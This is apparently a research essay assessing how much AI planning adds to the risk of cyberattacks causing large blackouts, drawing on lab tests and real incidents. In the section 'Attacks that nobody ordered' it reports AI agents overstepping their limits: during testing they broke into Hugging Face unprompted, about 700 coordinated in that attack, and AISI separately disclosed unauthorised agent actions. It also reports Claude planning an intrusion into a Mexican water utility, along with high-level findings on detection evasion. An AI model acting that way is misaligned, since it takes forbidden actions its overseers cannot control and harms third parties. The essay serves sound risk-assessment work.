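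AISI described only the models' behaviour, though, not what happened inside them. A model may write about hypotheses because security researchers do, and Mitchell's warning about written reasoning applies here too. Imitation alone is unlikely to explain success in all 23 completed runs, but that success doesn't show how much was due to good hypotheses and how much to persistence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, enough for many failed experiments. It would help to know how many experiments the agents needed before each advance, and whether they needed fewer as they learned more about the network.

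### Conditions that helped or hindered the models

AISI tested the models' capabilities with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start that they should have reached only after compromising other computers. They had no login credentials, but Mathur reports that AISI acknowledged they had started from "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore doesn't show that either model could have broken in from outside. The next version will use two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur. AISI explains that the older ranges begin once the attacker has network access, so they don't test the break-in either.

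None of the simulated networks had active defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intrusions, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had even less protection, and AISI did not penalise agents for actions that would have triggered an alert. A real attacker would have to be more careful, which would make experimenting slower or riskier.

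Help Net Security lists several smaller limits. AISI turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers did not have updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was narrow, and the network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and the range lacked the outdated systems and careless users that weaken real networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because the new behaviour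 suggests the models can do more than the test showed.

GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any of Irregular's fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's findings. But the two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning. The unintended head start may also explain part of the difference. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-6 Astra can compromise some well-protected networks once it is inside, but not that it can compromise all of them.

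Zero Energy is also a company network, so an agent can solve it without disturbing any physical process. The result shows that an agent can get through an office network, but not that it can predict what happens when a power line disconnects.

### Frenos's attack plans

The Frenos study from October 2026 dealt with industrial systems, but it tested mainly whether models could write plans. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, its 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at complete plans and 576 simulated runs. The ten models included six frontier models and four open-weight ones. Key4biz's *Come l'AI aiuta a pianificare attacchi cyber a reti elettriche e idriche* gives these success rates for complete plans:

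| Models | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos told the models about the target, the access they already had, the actions they could take and the objective. This made the task close to classical planning, which the best models in Corrêa and colleagues' study did well. A real attacker would have to gather this information first, and for a power grid, that might be harder than writing the plan. Frenos tested each plan in a simulation, so whether a 90% success rate would apply to a real plant depends on how well the simulation matches it.

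The study also distinguishes *coverage*, the share of attack paths for which a model produced a working plan at least once, from *consistency*, the share of all attempts that worked. Suppose two models try 20 problems five times each. One solves every problem exactly once, so its coverage is 100% and its consistency is 20%. The other solves only the same four problems every time, so its coverage and consistency are both 20%. The percentages in the table measure consistency.

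Coverage matters more to someone who can tell a working plan from a broken one, because they can ask several times and keep the best answer. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 36.2% of the time would produce at least one working plan in five attempts about 89% of the time, nearly as good as a single attempt by one of the strongest models. Real attempts probably aren't independent, because METR found that a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same problems. Someone who can't check the plans gains nothing from asking again, because they don't know which one to use.

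The models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed privileges they didn't have. In both cases they failed to keep track of preconditions, as in the Blocksworld plan that stacked a block the robot hand had never picked up. A novice could easily miss such errors, but Key4biz points out that a competent person could catch them, so the success rates may understate how useful the weaker models would be to an expert.

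Frenos has a commercial interest in these results because it sells simulated attack tests to the operators of critical infrastructure. Frenos (2026) announced a free test in May to help them prepare for models like Claude Mythos Preview. It also hasn't named the models in the study, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them or check whether the gap between 90% and 32% reflects the age of the models, refusals to help or real differences in planning ability. Such a large gap is still plausible, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded in every completed run.

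### Tests with real industrial equipment

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested whether AI models could carry out attacks, not just write plans for them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory that imitates a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight of the company's objectives, and in the last test one moved the arm. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes.

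The models also revised their plans. In one test, when a change had no visible effect, the model traced the problem to having made the change in the wrong place and corrected it. This required finding the reason for the failure rather than just trying something else. Some defences slowed the models or blocked particular actions, but the models often found another way. According to Help Net Security, the models mostly did things that a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster.

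The operators gave the models the boundaries of the network and general instructions, but no technical documents. A person had to approve every attempt to exploit a weakness and every action with a physical effect. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the findings are preliminary and that the company didn't name its two models. A list of achieved objectives shows what the models did at least once, but not how often they would succeed if someone repeated the test.

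In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents could cause a harmful physical condition and sustain it. They connected four commercial controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, to simulations of four physical processes. Agents based on five families of language models made 240 attempts. The agents started with network access to the controller and a description of the process, but had to work out how the controller's data related to the process.

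The agents succeeded in 75 runs, or 31.3%. In 98 runs, they never read valid data from the controller. In another 62, they changed something connected to the process but didn't achieve the intended lasting effect. Zhou and colleagues explain that a controller can accept a change that makes no difference to the process, or the controller's own program can undo the change. An agent may therefore treat an accepted change as a success when it has no physical effect or only a brief one.

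The agents seem to have relied on watching the process and adjusting their actions. Among runs where the agent had changed something connected to the process, it succeeded in 64.0% of those where it could observe the process in more detail, compared with 44.2% of the others. Adjusting this way is harder for an attacker who sees only part of a system. Each simulated process was also much simpler than a power grid, where equipment and operators in many places respond to the same disturbance.

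*CritBench* (2026) tests five language models on 81 tasks set in digital substations, where a power grid changes voltages and switches lines. The easier tasks mostly involve finding and collecting information, while the harder ones include affecting the physical process. Even a perfect score on these separate tasks wouldn't show that a model can predict how losing a substation would affect the rest of the grid.

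### What the tests leave out

None of these tests pitted the models against people who were watching for intrusions and trying to stop them. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes another Booz Allen test on a defended network, which used intrusion-detection sensors to help score the models. Those sensors record intruders, whereas a security team could also remove them.

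Other results suggest that AI systems are still weak at avoiding detection. Before the Astra models came out, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) concluded that AI systems left warning signals when they faced defences and that their performance varied a lot from run to run. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol (51%) and GPT-6 Astra (52%), even though Astra did better on the other skills. This weakness would matter a great deal in an attack lasting 15 hours, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, because a security team would have time to respond. In a 16-minute attack, the team would have very little chance unless its defences worked automatically.

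No test used a live physical process that serves customers and keeps changing whether or not the agent acts. Booz Allen used real machinery, but in an isolated laboratory where a person approved each dangerous action. PLCBench used real controllers with simulated processes. Future tests probably won't use a live process either, because no responsible operator would let an agent attack a working power station. Better simulations can make tests more realistic, but only comparing them with the real system can show whether they leave out something important.

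Each range also represents only one organisation, while GovAI's largest scenario involves dozens to hundreds of targets. Success at one site doesn't show that an agent could coordinate attacks on many. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took a little over five hours and its median run about three times as long, even though every run was on the same network. Attacks on different sites would probably vary more in length, so some would be ready hours before others and would have to remain undetected in the meantime. If the operators of one site discovered the attack, they could warn the others.

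## What have real attacks on power and water systems shown?

Real attackers face conditions that the tests leave out, such as security teams and equipment serving customers. In the publicly known cases, the power cuts attackers caused lasted hours at most, and nobody has shown that AI contributed to any of them.

| Attack | Suspected attacker | Known preparation | Effect on the public | Role of AI |
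| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Sandworm, a Russian group | Months | About 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours | None |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Sandworm | Months | Parts of Kyiv without power, restored within hours | None |
| Poland, December 2025 | Russian state hackers | Possibly nine months at one plant | No loss of heating, grid stayed stable | Not established |
| Mexico, January 2026 | Unknown | Hours to find the industrial systems, otherwise unknown | No known effect on the water supply | Did much of the technical work |
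| US water systems, July 2026 | Possibly Iran-linked hackers | Unknown | Boil-water notices and pressure changes in some towns | Unproven |
| Britain, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers, according to newspapers | Unknown | None known, but a small plant was offline for four days | Unproven |

### Months of preparation, hours without power

The first documented cyberattack to cause a large power cut hit three Ukrainian distribution companies on 23 December 2015. UA.News' *From NotPetya to Aeroflot* (2026) reports that staff had to switch to manual control to restore power. Another attack cut power to parts of Kyiv in 2016, but neither outage came close to a wide-area blackout. Ukraine stopped a further attempt in 2022. Skilled teams spent months preparing the 2015 and 2016 attacks, before language models of today's kind existed.

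*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains such limited results partly by a trade-off that the researcher Maschmeyer described. Attackers want speed, intensity and control, but gaining one usually means losing some of the others. A team that wants a large effect at a chosen moment therefore needs a long time to prepare.

Bahrami and colleagues think AI could change this, because attacks are limited by how fast people can study targets, how many operations they can run at once and how soon they can prepare the next attack. If attacks came faster than repairs, damage that is reversible each time could become permanent in practice. If every attack caused a six-hour outage, one attack every six months would leave customers without power for about 0.14% of the year, while one a week would raise that to 3.6%. However, the attackers would have to find a new way in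 each time the operators closed the last one. Several of the researchers work for companies that build AI security tools or hacking agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

Russia's war against Ukraine suggests that hacking is often not the best way to turn off a city's power. Bahrami and colleagues note that the cyberattacks at the start of the 2022 invasion were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly. In December 2026, Russian strikes caused prolonged outages in Kyiv. Hackers who attacked the city's electricity distributor at the time replaced its homepage with propaganda, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*.

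A short outage can still help an army. Bahrami and colleagues describe how Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela, and they credit the cyber operation with good timing. The operation only supported the special forces, though, and it is unclear whether the US could repeat it or what part, if any, AI played in the power cut.

### Thirty Polish sites and no blackout

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to cyberattacks, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept producing electricity, and security software blocked the attack on the heating plant.

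In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine, but the operators reacted quickly, so the interruption was short and the heating stayed on. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it.

Investigators agree that Russia was behind the attack but disagree about which group carried it out. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to the FSB, a Russian intelligence service, according to Paganini's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (2026). The security companies ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, according to *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Suspicious activity at the large plant had begun in March 2025, nine months before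 the attack, but CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same people were behind both.

The attack on the farms seems to have been partly automated, but ordinary scripts can do that, so the automation isn't evidence of AI. A language model may have helped the attackers write some of their code. But Sandworm cut off power to far more people ten years earlier without a language model.

CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to the farms that they might have interrupted generation, but the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The attackers therefore hit dozens of sites on one day, the lower end of what GovAI's largest scenario requires, without choosing sites whose loss would have destabilised the grid. They may not have wanted a blackout, or they may not have understood how little the farms mattered to the grid. Either way, the number of sites attackers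 reach is a poor guide to the size of the outage they can cause.

Other European cases were small too. Officials linked Russia to attacks on a Swedish heating plant, a Norwegian dam and a Danish water company, according to Newsday. The Danish attack left some houses without water.

### Claude in a Mexican water utility

The clearest case of attackers using AI against infrastructure comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine those related to the break-in at the utility.

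Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote and improved the attacker's software, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. The attacker hadn't set out to reach industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Within hours of entering the office network, Claude identified a server used to monitor and control industrial equipment and rated it a valuable target. Its attempts to break into the server failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the controls.

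This is real uplift, because Claude gave the attacker knowledge they lacked, and Dragos estimates that it reduced days or weeks of programming to hours. However, recognising a type of industrial system takes general knowledge of the kind found in manuals. The attack failed before anyone had to predict how pumps or water pressure would respond to a change, so it provides no evidence about whether Claude could have predicted this.

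Gambit found that the attackers had broken into several of the other organisations by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Dragos concludes that current AI models don't give attackers new industrial capabilities, and says it hasn't seen autonomous AI attacks that disrupt infrastructure. This is a credible description of what attackers had done by early 2026, especially since Dragos sells industrial security and has little reason to play down the threat. It is a less reliable guide to later models, since AISI's tests showed rapid progress during 2026.

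### AI-written code and American water systems

Attackers disrupted water systems in the United States in the summer of 2026, and officials found that attackers were using AI-written code against industrial equipment. The public evidence doesn't establish that AI caused the disruption.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) observed attacks on more than 100 water and wastewater systems in at least 12 states in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that none had caused significant disruption. The headline refers to utilities, but CISA counted internet-connected systems, and one utility may have several. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reports that the attacks did lead to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to run equipment by hand for long periods.

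On 19 August, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller. The sectors at risk include energy and water. The agencies called it an active threat, but described the activity as reconnaissance and developing capabilities, which are preparations for an attack. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies didn't identify the attackers.

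A link to the water attacks is plausible because the same type of controller played a key role in them, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). But attackers could have used AI-written scripts at some sites and older tools at others. The existence of a script also doesn't show whether it saved an expert an afternoon's work or gave a novice something they couldn't have written. Neither would be evidence that an AI system had planned the attack.

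Suspicion of Iran comes partly from a different campaign. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory first published with other agencies in April, blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for attacks on industrial controllers. That makes Iran a reasonable suspect in July, but it doesn't identify who used AI to write the scripts.

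### Four days offline in Britain

On 22 August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to the Iranian regime had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government has confirmed an incident but has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* notes that the Financial Times also attributed the attack to Iran-linked hackers. But SecurityWeek found that other newspapers had based their stories largely on the Telegraph's, so the number of articles isn't a good measure of how well the claim is supported.

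The plant was small, and a government spokesperson quoted in The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) said there was never a risk to the wider energy system. The four days therefore refer to the plant's downtime, not to a blackout. They are also weak evidence of the attackers' skill, because recovery time depends on the extent of the damage. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) that four days could be a fairly quick recovery from a serious attack.

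No public evidence shows that the hackers used AI. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that even the type of plant and the devices the hackers had accessed were unknown. He had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the American water attacks. If he is right, AI may have been used in Britain too, but that would mean inferring from one uncertain case to another.

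### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. METR's independent investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. AISI later disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests, but knew of no real-world harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI had switched off some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. These incidents are evidence that agents can coordinate in large numbers and go beyond their instructions, but they involved no physical process and so tell us nothing about power grids.

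### What held the attackers back?

Small sites don't seem hard to break into. Attackers reached dozens of farms in Poland and disrupted water systems in several American states. AI is probably making this easier. In November 2026 the FBI warned about an AI tool that lets people with limited technical skills automate several stages of an intrusion, according to International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Some attackers gained privileged access in less than three hours, and energy companies were among the targets. CISA said later that month that such tools let attackers work faster and target more organisations, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit (MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). Neither report mentions a power cut.

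A large grid is harder to get into, but some attackers may already have partial access. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, thinks hackers have probably entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting for the right time to act. If so, they may not yet have a reason to attack. A government that blacked out part of the United States would risk retaliation, so it might hold back until a war. However, access to an office network doesn't give hackers control of the grid's equipment.

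Lack of will can't fully explain why hacking has caused so little disruption. Russia clearly wants to cut off Ukraine's electricity and has some of the world's most experienced grid hackers, yet it relies mainly on military strikes. One reason may be that a strike can destroy equipment, while operators have often reversed the effects of hacking within hours. If Iran-linked hackers were behind the 2026 attacks on Britain and the United States, they too were willing to cause disruption but caused little.

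For attacks with a physical effect, knowledge of the particular plant seems to matter more than access. AI has made part of this knowledge easier to get. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain industrial devices or study their technical manuals before attacking such devices. A language model has already learned much of what the manuals contain, but not how a particular plant will respond to a change. No public case shows an AI system correctly predicting such a response in a real attack.

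Coordination is harder to judge. The Polish attackers hit many sites on the same day, but they seem to have done similar things at many of them, which takes less coordination than a plan in which the action at one site depends on what has happened at another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information on a large scale, but they worked in a computer network where they could see the results of their actions. No publicly known attack has combined coordination on that scale with a good understanding of how the sites affect a grid.

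Someone who only wants a local outage may need none of this. In November 2026, physical sabotage at a substation in the Austrian city of Linz left 20,000 households without power for an hour, according to krone.at's *We've never faced a threat like this before*. No outage that large has been reported from the Polish or British cyberattacks. Lack of will may therefore be the main obstacle to causing a small outage, and a better plan from an AI system would add little. For a large outage, the record suggests that attackers also lack knowledge of the grid and the ability to coordinate actions that depend on one another.

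### Attacks that never become public

The public cases are a biased sample. The attack on the British plant became public after about a month, and the one on the smaller Polish plant after seven months. Other attacks may never become public, especially if the attackers have only gained access and are waiting. An outage caused by hackers could also be mistaken for an ordinary fault, like the short circuit that the Israeli electric utility blamed for power cuts in several cities in November 2026 (UA.News' *A blackout occurred in Israel due to a short circuit*).

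AI's role is even easier to miss. If an attacker asks a language model for advice while preparing, the conversation leaves no trace on the victim's computers. Researchers know so much about the Mexican case because Gambit recovered the attacker's materials. Other attackers may use AI just as heavily without anybody finding out. There is also a bias toward overstating AI's role, since AI attracts attention and security companies can use it to sell their products. The British case appeared in news coverage about AI-assisted attacks before anyone had shown that the hackers used AI.

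The lack of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. No publicly known cyberattack has caused a wide-area blackout in the 11 years since the first Ukrainian attack. If such blackouts occurred at random at a constant average rate of one every four years, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 11 years (e^(−11/4) ≈ 0.06). The rate may not be constant, because for almost all of those years attackers had nothing like the best models of late 2026.

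## How much would better AI planning add to the risk of a large blackout?

The argument that AI systems with better planning skills make a large blackout much more likely has four premises:

1. Attackers haven't caused a large blackout because they lack the skill to plan one.
2. AI systems now supply that skill.
3. Some governments or groups want to cause a large blackout.
4. The other barriers in their way are weak.

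The argument fails if any premise is false, since a good plan is no use to someone who can't get into the right computers or doesn't want to. How likely the premises are to be true depends on the size of the blackout. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report for GovAI examines a very large one, in which an attack on the US grid causes $100 billion in damage.

### Ten thousand times Ukraine

In that scenario, around 100 million people lose power for roughly a week. GovAI estimates that this is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

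We can check this comparison in person-hours, the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they go without it. GovAI's scenario has 100 million people without power for 168 hours, or 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. If each customer represents 2.5 people on average and the average outage lasted three hours, the attack caused about 1.7 million person-hours of outage, and GovAI's scenario is about 10,000 times larger. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts over 200,000 people rather than customers, which would raise the ratio to about 28,000, so the claim holds with either count.

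To match GovAI's scenario, an attacker would have to cut power to about 180 times as many people as in Ukraine, for 56 times as long. Accidental blackouts have come much closer to the scenario's number of people than to its duration. If all 50 million people in the 2003 North American blackout had been without power for a full day, the total would have been 1.2 billion person-hours, or 7% of the scenario's total.

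The cost estimate also looks reasonable, at about $6 per person-hour. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) puts the cost of the 2003 blackout at less than $10 billion, which is at most about $8 per person-hour if we again assume a full day.

An older and better-known scenario is much more expensive. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers cutting power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. They estimated that this would cost the US economy $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal. Lloyd's wanted to know what such an attack would mean for insurers, and these figures don't measure how likely it is.

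Johansmeyer, who has worked in the insurance industry, finds these figures implausible. He asks how a blackout affecting twice as many people as the one in 2003 could cost more than 24 times as much. That comparison ignores duration, and a blackout lasting weeks could cost far more per person than one lasting a day. The history of cyberattacks in general is stronger evidence for his view. No cyber incident has cost more than $40 billion, and all the catastrophic ones from 1998 to 2024 together cost about $326 billion. Of 873 operations in a database covering 2005 to 2023, only eight destroyed data or sabotaged something at an energy facility.

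Johansmeyer concludes that a cyberattack is highly unlikely to black out tens of millions of people. His data are a good guide to what past attackers achieved, but they end before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work.

### What attackers are short of

Knake wrote in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, an older Council on Foreign Relations memo, that such an attack would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with broad expertise. He therefore saw states as the main threat. Better AI planning wouldn't automatically provide the resources or the team.

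*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks and that AI is removing that limit. This is plausible, but a larger number of ordinary attacks on offices and hospitals would not cause a blackout.

GovAI looked at two ways an attack could cost $100 billion: physically damaging critical equipment, or triggering a cascading blackout and then prolonging it. The main constraint seems to be coordinating work on dozens to hundreds of targets, and neither route depended on solving a single narrow technical problem.

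This counts against the premise about planning skill if "planning" only means writing a plan. An AI system that solved one hard technical problem would change little, because no single problem is stopping attackers. But coordination is partly a planning task, since somebody has to decide what happens at each site and what to do when an attempt fails. The premise could still hold if "planning" also includes running a very large operation.

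AI systems have demonstrated only part of that skill, because the Frenos and AISI tests dealt with one organisation at a time and didn't require predicting how a whole grid would respond.

### A thousand agents instead of a hundred specialists

Attackers who lack enough skilled people to work on hundreds of targets at once could run hundreds of copies of a model instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that AI programs could coordinate attacks on many targets simultaneously and let individuals cause disruption that once took a government. About 700 agents have since joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody ordered. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so 200 such runs would cost about $34,000, much less than a team of specialists.

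This is a serious objection to GovAI's reassuring conclusion, and it is probably right about labour. However, labour is only part of coordination.

Attackers can sometimes reach hundreds of sites without much coordination. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers disrupted refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and reportedly causing fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* reports no confirmed evidence that they used AI. The attackers could repeat the same action everywhere because food spoils in one shop regardless of what happens in the others. A wide-area blackout, however, depends on how the effects at different sites combine, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how difficult it is to cause one.

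More agents also don't remove the barriers of access, detection and recovery.

Each agent needs access to its target. AISI's agents started inside the network, so their success is weak evidence of how many of 200 real organisations they could enter. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* notes that the United States has over 7,000 power plants on three separate grids, and argues that attackers will struggle to cause simultaneous effects if they can't get into many networks at once. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) points out that the spread of small generators increases the number of sites an attacker would have to disrupt.

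The same fragmentation leaves many weakly defended sites. McDonnell reports that some small utilities have a single IT employee, and the energy official Alexander Fitzsimmons told him that attackers have more targets as the grid expands to meet demand from AI. But a small utility is easier to break into partly because it is small, and the rest of the grid can usually keep running without it.

*Detection.* Suppose attackers have to stay hidden in 100 networks, and defenders have a 3% chance of noticing them in each one. The attackers should expect three discoveries, and their chance of avoiding any is about 5% (0.97 to the power of 100). One discovery needn't ruin the attack, but it can lead to a warning that makes it harder to stay in the other 99. Adding agents raises the risk of detection unless each agent also gets better at hiding, and Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion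 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. However, faster agents need to stay hidden for less time.

Copies of one model may also share its weaknesses, so 50 copies could all get stuck on the same problem, whereas 50 engineers with different backgrounds probably wouldn't.

Spain had its power back 16 hours after its grid collapsed completely in 2025. GovAI's scenario lasts about ten times as long, and for most of that time the attackers could no longer rely on surprise. They would have to keep defeating engineers who know the grid, can disconnect computers and can switch equipment by hand. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, says that AI cyberattacks, like earthquakes, will be big and probably impossible to stop entirely, but that societies can likely recover if they prepare.

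Large numbers of agents therefore weaken but do not remove the constraint that GovAI identified. They would help most with work that attackers can do separately at each site, and least with keeping a country's power off once everybody knows about the attack.

### Who would want a week without power?

Some people plausibly want a large blackout, but they are mostly not the people who could cause one. AI would also help the two groups by different amounts.

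**Low-skilled groups** include terrorists and lone individuals. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that small non-state groups may be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. Low-skilled groups also have the most to gain from AI because they have so little expertise. But an AI system would have to do nearly everything for them, including noticing its own mistakes. GovAI adds that a system able to take such a group all the way to a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas.

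This is less reassuring about smaller attacks. A group that only wants to cut power to a town doesn't need hundreds of agents, and an AI system that helps it get into one poorly defended utility might be enough.

**Criminals** mostly want money, and a week-long national blackout is a bad way to make it because victims would have trouble paying and several governments would be looking for the culprits. But criminals can do great harm unintentionally. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, has halted fuel pipelines and health services, and that Costa Rica declared a national emergency over one such campaign in 2022. AI lets criminals attack more organisations, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that more attacks make an accidental catastrophe more likely. Better planning wouldn't add to this risk,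 since an accidental blackout doesn't require a plan, and might reduce it slightly by helping criminals avoid effects they don't want.

**States** are the only actors likely to have the money, people and patience for the largest attacks. GovAI considers it unclear how much AI would add to the risk from the most capable states, because they may already have the capacity, and the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to be what holds them back outside active conflict. Experts in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) said that states understand the risks of attacking the United States directly, and thought accidental escalation at least as likely as a targeted attack.

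Deterrence depends on politics, though, and can weaken quickly. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026) describes how airstrikes in February 2026 raised tensions when the threat was already growing. A government already under attack has less to lose from retaliation.

Better planning may therefore matter most for a state between these extremes, one that is in a conflict and has competent hackers but can't yet run an operation on the scale GovAI describes. It would have the motive and some of the access, and AI could add labour and organisation. Such states are a smaller group than everyone with an AI system, but they are more worrying than novices or the major powers in peacetime.

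### What happens when only the plan gets better

The barriers interact, and a simple model shows how. An attack produces a large blackout only if somebody attempts it, the plan would work on the real grid, the attackers get into enough sites unnoticed, and the outage outlasts the repairs. The expected number of such blackouts per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of each remaining condition, given that the earlier ones hold. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and aren't estimates of the real risk:

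| | Without AI | AI improves only the plan | AI improves everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The plan would work on the real grid | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Attackers get into enough sites unnoticed | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| The outage lasts a week despite repairs | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Expected large blackouts per year | 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.0024 |
| Average time between them | 100,000 years | 12,500 years | about 420 years |

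If only the plan improves, the risk rises eightfold but stays tiny, because two of the other numbers are close to zero. Even a perfect plan couldn't raise it more than tenfold. If a blackout causes $100 billion in damage, the expected loss rises from $1 million to $8 million a year, which is small for a national grid.

If AI raises all four numbers, the risk becomes 240 times as large and the expected loss reaches $240 million a year. Apart from the better plan, the increases are twofold, fivefold and threefold, and none of them looks dramatic by itself. Someone who examined each barrier separately could easily miss the combined effect.

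Some evidence suggests that AI raises several risk factors at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage per attack. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause across the models.

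The estimates come from nine human experts for one of the attacks, and from language models playing experts for the others. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the probabilities of success. So the number of people who will try is among the hardest things to estimate, and tests of AI systems don't measure it.

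Planning can also affect access, although the table treats the two as separate. A planner who understood a particular grid very well might find a way to cause the same blackout with fewer sites, which would be easier to enter and to hide in. A better plan would then raise the third number as well as the second. The size of this effect depends on how well models can predict the response of a real grid in a particular operating state, which is the ability they have demonstrated least.

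### Should the alarm go off at $10 billion?

Several AI companies use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards before it continues developing a model or releases it. Companies and governments have to decide how large a disaster to plan for when they set a threshold.

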